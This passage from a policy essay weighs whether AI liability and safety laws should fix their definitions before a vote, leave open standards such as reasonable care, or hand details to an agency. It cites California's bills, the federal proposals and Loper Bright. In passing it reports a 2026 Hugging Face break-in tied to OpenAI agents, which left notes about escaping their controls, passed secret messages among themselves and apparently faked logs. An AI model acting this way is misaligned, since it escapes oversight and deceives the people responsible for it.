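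Both versions have fair arguments behind them. The case for holding the developer liable is that the criminal may be anonymous or penniless, and the developer chose to publish. But few companies would publish capable models if they had to pay for everything strangers did with them, and defenders such as Hugging Face would lose a useful resource. A compromise would make the developer liable for foreseeable changes to a model only if it had published the model without reasonable testing.

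### Investigations by December 2026

State officials have mostly avoided the CFAA's problem with intent by using consumer protection law. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to examine whether its safety controls and oversight violated the state's consumer law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). California's Rob Bonta announced a subpoena on 1 October, which Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes as part of a broader investigation into cybersecurity risks from the company's models. Delaware's Department of Justice had also subpoenaed OpenAI by early November, a year after approving its restructuring as a for-profit company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

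Members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Sam Altman in September asking about the break-in. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Hawley called the leadership's decisions "reckless". Some experts suggested to CyberScoop that the Federal Trade Commission could treat unauthorised hacks by agents as unfair or deceptive practices. CBS News reported in October that the commission had subpoenaed both OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations.

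Subpoenas only gather evidence, and any case based on recklessness or negligence would depend on who at OpenAI knew what, and when. In August, fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve all its records of the break-in. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that these records include notes an agent left itself about escaping its controls. If an employee read the notes before the attack, the notes would count as a warning, much like the two warnings in the accounting case.

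## Must the definitions be settled before a law is passed?

A legislature that wants to respond to the break-ins of 2026 has three options, each with serious defenders. It can finish its definitions before it votes, pass an open duty such as "reasonable care" and let courts interpret it, or pass a law now and tell an agency to refine the terms.

### The case for defining first

In September 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet told California's legislature that they would oppose SB 53 unless legislators amended it further. A bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) reproduces most of their letter. One complaint was about the clause that protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger". The business groups wrote that "a brightline threshold is needed" because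 researchers working on something new may disagree about what is risky. They also thought a fine of up to $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

Unclear terms are harder on small companies. A $50,000 legal opinion on whether a statute applies would be 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year and 5% for one that makes $1 million. Loose wording also lets an enforcer choose among many possible offenders, as the police did under Jacksonville's vagrancy ordinance.

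A bad definition can last a long time. Singer and colleagues warn that a premature response to AI "risks entrenching ineffective policies", though they also warn against delay. The export controls on intrusion software support the warning about acting too early. Governments agreed on flawed wording in 2013, and the corrected American rule took effect more than eight years later.

Curl takes the milder position that officials should resolve ambiguous terms before a statute takes effect, even if legislators didn't do so before the vote. Otherwise companies guess what the law means, prosecutors and private plaintiffs sue, and courts issue conflicting rulings. Curl expects "something resembling clarity" only after years of this.

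### The case for an open standard

SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In August 2024 Senator Wiener's office defended the term "reasonable care", saying that centuries of common law had settled its meaning as the care a reasonable person would take.

An open standard, such as a duty of reasonable care, can cover events that its drafters didn't foresee. Hardly anyone writing a statute in 2024 would have included a rule about hundreds of agents leaving one another secret messages, but a court applying that duty could still ask whether OpenAI should have noticed the messages. A company also can't escape the duty by staying just below a numerical threshold.

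The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews a policy blueprint that includes liability for severe harms. The institute thinks liability is "what would give the other obligations consequences". But it also calls liability the hardest part to specify, because the blueprint states it as a single principle that somebody still has to turn into a workable standard.

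A court might set that standard too low. A California law requires "reasonable measures" to keep chatbots from producing sexual content for minors, and Curl points out that what counts as reasonable often depends on what most companies already do. Companies that know this have little reason to do more. The problem could be worse at the frontier, where the industry consists of about five companies.

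But courts don't have to accept an industry's habits. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost barges of coal in a storm off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working receivers, and neither did most other tugs on that coast. Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable anyway, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. A judge could similarly find that every leading AI developer had been careless. Hand could rule only after the barges had sunk, however, and that delay is a serious drawback if the loss is a hospital network or a power grid.

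### The case for acting now and refining later

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI argues in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Congress should give an agency broad power to write the details through rulemaking, and that the government needs to start well before it knows exactly what to require. If AI becomes a grave national security problem within a few years, officials will need technical expertise that they can't acquire in days or months. An agency that has spent those years running audits and writing rules would have some of it.

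Bullock's best examples are state laws that leave nobody to supply the details. Illinois's SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and auditors must have "demonstrated competence". Auditing of frontier developers is too new for either phrase to mean much, and the act gives no agency explicit power to clarify them. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete to be the least demanding. xAI complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices. Bullock sees no realistic way to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors do.

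Delaying a law until its definitions are good also doesn't protect companies from vague government powers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public. Officials were improvising with powers not designed for AI, and Bullock notes that the company received no due process. Anthropic would probably have fared better under a statute with an imperfect definition and a right of appeal.

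Many people who want Congress to act quickly want an agency to write the definitions. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, compares the present with Congress's failure to regulate social media and concludes that "we can't wait". In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups ask for a law that would "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards, but they don't propose the standards themselves.

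This approach depends on the agency's willingness to regulate. Bullock concedes that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, has generally been sceptical about AI safety, so the department might write weak rules or none. Bullock would still pass the statute so that the powers exist if officials change their minds. That is a reasonable bet if states can keep their own laws in the meantime, but a much worse one otherwise.

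### What does precision cost?

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares rules and standards by when someone has to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do most of the work for a rule in advance, because they have to investigate the subject and choose the content. A standard takes little work to write, but people have to work out what it requires each time they apply it, such as when a company plans a product or a court judges what the company did.

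In an invented example, a rule costs 10 to write and 0.1 per use, and a standard costs 1 to write and 1 per use. After n uses, the totals are:

rule = 10 + 0.1n

standard = 1 + n

| Uses (invented example) | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.1 | 2 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 20 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 1,001 |

The totals are equal at ten uses, and after that the rule's total is lower. So a law that people apply constantly should usually be a rule, while one they rarely apply can be a standard.

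The question "Who is a frontier developer?" rarely comes up. If five companies ask it once a year and the rule lasts only a year before the technology makes it obsolete, the rule costs 10.5 and the standard costs 6. If the rule lasts three years, the question comes up 15 times, and the rule costs 11.5 while the standard costs 16. Much of the argument about compute thresholds is about how long they will last.

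The question of whether a request is an attack comes up constantly. At a million security requests a day, the standard would cost about 1,000,000 a day and the rule about 100,000. A legislature could spend a thousand times as much on writing the rule as on writing the standard, and the rule would still cost far less overall.

American state laws set an exact number for who is a frontier developer, a question few companies need to ask, and mostly leave "cyberattack" undefined. This is less backwards than it appears, because the laws don't regulate individual requests. They require developers to plan for catastrophic cyberattacks, which a company might do a few times a year. The missing definition would cause many more problems in a statute that forbade models to assist attacks, because developers would then have to apply the term to every answer to a security question.

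The example also assumes that the rule gives the right answers. Suppose it is wrong 5% of the time and each mistake costs 20, while the standard is never wrong. Mistakes then raise the average cost of using the rule from 0.1 to 1.1, and the standard is cheaper however many times people use it. Kaplow separates this problem from the question of timing. A rule gives wrong answers because it is too simple, and lawmakers can write a complicated rule in advance, as the American government eventually did for exports of hacking tools. But a complicated rule costs more to use each time, especially for people without lawyers.

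A court ruling can also turn a standard into something like a rule. Suppose the tenth use leads to a lawsuit that costs 10 and clarifies the meaning, so that each later use costs only 0.1. After 100 uses the total is 30, more than the 20 for a rule but much less than the 101 for a standard that never becomes clearer. Defenders of reasonable care are counting on such rulings. This works well for car accidents, which produce thousands of cases a year. But there are only about five frontier developers, and most would rather settle out of court than have a judge define their duties, so clarifying the standard this way could take a very long time.

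### How did California's two bills handle this?

SB 1047 combined an open duty of care with a way to update its coverage. A new Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance, set auditing standards and adopted regulations to change which models the bill covered. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would have considered factors including the quality of its written safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, argues that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That understates the duty, since a court could have found a developer's policy inadequate even if the developer had followed it.

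The possible penalties increased the financial risk of this uncertainty. If a model caused death, injury or certain other harms, a first offence could cost the developer up to 10% of what it had spent on training compute, and a repeat offence up to 30%. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at the round prices used earlier, the maximum penalties would be about $17 million and $50 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

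Newsom didn't criticise the phrase "reasonable care" in his veto message, so the veto doesn't prove that a bill with vague duties can't succeed, as people sometimes claim. He objected to how the bill selected models, and would presumably have done so even if the bill had listed every precaution. He also wrote that a framework "needs to keep pace with the technology itself" and should rest on evidence about how AI systems are developing. The Board would have at least partly met the first of these requirements, because it could have changed which models the bill covered without a vote of the legislature.

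The bill that Newsom signed a year later is harder to update. While trying to satisfy opponents, its drafters removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions. That left only the Department of Technology, which can recommend changes each year, including new metrics, but can't adopt them. The experts Newsom had appointed after the veto wanted more flexibility, and their report asked for ways to update the numbers quickly and "to change the metrics altogether".

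If the department recommends a change by the 1 January 2027 deadline and legislators pass it that year, it will normally take effect in January 2028. In Epoch AI's middle scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold between those dates. Legislators can act faster with an urgency bill, but that requires a two-thirds vote. The slow process is easier to defend for SB 53 than it would have been for SB 1047, because a company wrongly covered by SB 53 mostly has to publish documents. The process also leaves the decision to elected legislators, who answer to voters.

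Opponents also won a narrower definition of a critical safety incident. The committee's analysis records that the drafters limited certain categories to events that "actually result in harm". That made the categories clearer, because a company knows whether anybody has been hurt. The limit is also one reason OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the break-in at Hugging Face. Legislators had debated the definition in detail before they passed the law, and it still proved inadequate in its first serious case within a year. More time on the wording might have helped only if somebody involved had been worried about that sort of event.

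### Who would decide under the federal proposals?

However a statute defines "dangerous", someone will still have to judge whether a particular model meets the definition. The federal proposals give that judgement to different bodies. Hashim and colleagues describe the three bills that were before Congress in December 2026, and Hashim describes the draft that Anthropic circulated in October.

| Proposal | Who examines the model | Who can stop a release | If no official acts |
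|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | The government | The developer can release it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | The regulator, by withholding approval | The developer can't release it |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | The Commerce Secretary | The developer can release it if it meets federal standards |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | The developer can release it |

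The entry in the last column determines who is harmed by an unclear definition. If officials think a new model is about as likely as not to meet the statutory test for danger, the MONITOR Act's licensing system keeps it unreleased while they decide, which harms the developer. Under Anthropic's draft, the department has to make a detailed case to a judge, who will probably refuse the order if the evidence is evenly balanced. The public is then harmed if the model turns out to be dangerous.

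A licensing system also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement to assess models before release "binds in proportion to" the capacity of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). If CAISI has too few evaluators, officials must either delay safe models or approve models they haven't properly examined, and a better definition would not fix the shortage.

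The SAFE AI Act would leave the most to officials. CAISI could set safety standards and require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", without Congress having to choose the rate. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its outside evaluators would have more influence over what counts as adequate.

Anthropic's draft is the least flexible. Under it, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. It would also override state laws on frontier AI. Nat Purser of AVERI objects that a law overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". The draft would protect companies from a hostile administration, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after the export-control order in June. But a court hearing would provide much of that protection even if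 an agency wrote the standards.

The Senate proposal with a duty of care would mix the approaches, since Stan reports that its negotiators also wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. The law could leave the duty loosely defined because officials could decide what it requires without waiting for a lawsuit.

### How much can an agency decide for itself?

Until 2024, courts accepted a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if the judges would have read the statute differently. This rule came from a 1984 precedent called *Chevron*, which the US Supreme Court overturned in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned a statute that let the government require fishing boats to carry observers but didn't specify whether herring boats had to pay them. The agency decided that they did, at an estimated cost of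 up to $710 a day, and lower courts upheld its decision.

The Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's explanation persuasive, particularly when it draws on technical expertise, but they may no longer defer to the agency just because the statute is ambiguous.

Congress can still delegate decisions openly. Chief Justice John Roberts acknowledges in his opinion that some statutes expressly direct an agency to define a term, and others use flexible words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" that leave the agency room to choose. Courts must then identify the limits of the delegation and check that the agency has stayed within them and given good reasons.

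Three ways of writing the same clause would therefore have quite different results:

| Text of the statute | What a court would probably do |
|---|---|
| Duties apply to "frontier developers", with no definition | Decide the meaning itself |
| Duties apply to "frontier developers, as the Secretary defines them by regulation" | Accept a well-reasoned definition that fits the act's purpose |
| The same, with instructions to consider compute, spending and tested capabilities | Accept a well-reasoned definition based on those factors |

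The second version gives the Secretary the most freedom, but also gives a challenger the most room to argue that Congress never meant to cover a company such as a retailer. Listing the factors limits the Secretary and makes the definition easier to defend. Another doctrine requires clear authority from Congress before an agency makes a decision of vast economic and political importance. An order to stop selling a leading model might well qualify, so a legislature should grant that power explicitly.

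Bullock found this sort of gap in the Great American AI Act, the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. The draft would have let CAISI penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but it was unclear whether CAISI could penalise one for ignoring the auditor's advice. CAISI might have tried to fill the gap with its power to make "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the audit system. Bullock doubts that courts, which have been sceptical of such broad readings, would have allowed this, and recommends an explicit enforcement power.

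Anthropic's draft would require courts to decide "without deference," which goes further than *Loper Bright*. Judges already interpret the law independently, but they usually give weight to an agency's findings of fact, such as what a model did in a test. Under the draft, a judge would decide every question afresh, including technical ones that the department may know much more about.

*Loper Bright* interprets the statute that governs federal agencies, so it doesn't control how California's courts review state officials' interpretations of the law. At the federal level, though, Congress still has to draft carefully before the vote if it wants to act now and refine the definitions later. It can leave a numerical threshold to be set after the law passes, but it has to specify who will set it and within what limits.

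### What do different state definitions cost?

The enacted state laws now define a frontier developer in largely the same way, because New York has adopted California's thresholds. The Reason Foundation's complaint that the states "point in different directions" predates that change.

State laws could diverge again. California's AB 1 would lower the compute threshold to 10^25 operations, so a company whose largest model took 4 × 10^25 would be a frontier developer in California but not in New York or Illinois. Different thresholds would add little work, because the company counts its operations once and can compare the total with any number of them. Different wording would add more, because a company deciding whether copying a hospital's records was a "cyberattack" would have to analyse the same event separately under Connecticut's definition and California's undefined term.

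Different duties can matter more than either. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York allows 72 hours. A company covered by both laws would probably prepare to meet the shorter deadline everywhere, which gives New York's legislature some influence over how companies operate in California. This is awkward in a federal system but not obviously bad for safety, and the states can learn from each other's mistakes.

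Congress could remove the differences by overriding state laws. The Great American AI Act would have done so for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, for state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. But "specifically regulating" would need a definition too, because Bullock could find no federal statute that uses the phrase to override state laws, so there is no firm precedent for what it means. Some commentators thought it would cover only the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, while Bullock expected courts to read it more broadly. The act might have spared companies a few small differences between state definitions but led to years of litigation about which state laws still applied.

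The draft also shows that leaving terms to an agency doesn't by itself produce agreement. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from groups representing industry, civil society and labour. For Bullock, at least, the main obstacle was the loss of state laws.

### Can asking for definitions be a way to delay?

Asking for better definitions is a respectable way to delay a bill, because few people will argue for an unclear law. The history of SB 53 gives some reason to suspect that motive. To meet opponents' concerns, its drafters had already dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The three business groups still opposed the bill unless it was amended further, although the committee noted that some groups might not have had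 time to respond to the latest amendments.

The groups also weren't consistent about clarity. They wanted a bright line for whistleblowers but objected to the revenue threshold, which is a very clear line. They asked instead for a focus on "model risk," which is much harder to define than revenue.

But the groups raised two real problems in their letter, and legislators would have ignored both if they had dismissed it as a self-interested delaying tactic. The groups argued that a revenue threshold would miss small companies with dangerous models, and it does miss the distiller described earlier. They also warned that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days of discovering an incident. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the outside findings about faked logs came about five weeks after OpenAI's announcement.

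It is more useful to ask whether critics offer replacement wording and would accept the bill with it. Critics who say only that the terms need more study give legislators no proposal to vote on. The business groups did make some specific requests, including 60 days to correct a violation and an exemption for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified.

Delaying a law has drawbacks even when its critics are sincere. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so California had neither law for 15 months. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington", and argued that the choice was between developing rules "thoughtfully today or reactively tomorrow". The export-control order against Anthropic nine months later was an example of a reactive rule.

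Legislators still have to settle some terms before a vote. If an engineer can go to prison for breaking a rule, legislators should decide what it forbids and what mental state the offence requires. They should also set the limits of any power they give an agency. A compute threshold or a list of hacking tests can more safely wait, as long as the law works in the meantime.

Passing the law and postponing its effective date gives officials time to finish the definitions, but legislators can postpone the date again. California's legislature moved the start of its law on labelling AI-generated content from January to August 2026. A provisional definition is safer, because the duties can take effect before the final one is ready. Biden's 2023 executive order set a provisional compute threshold. The Commerce Department never finished the criteria meant to replace it, but companies knew from the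 first day which models they had to report.
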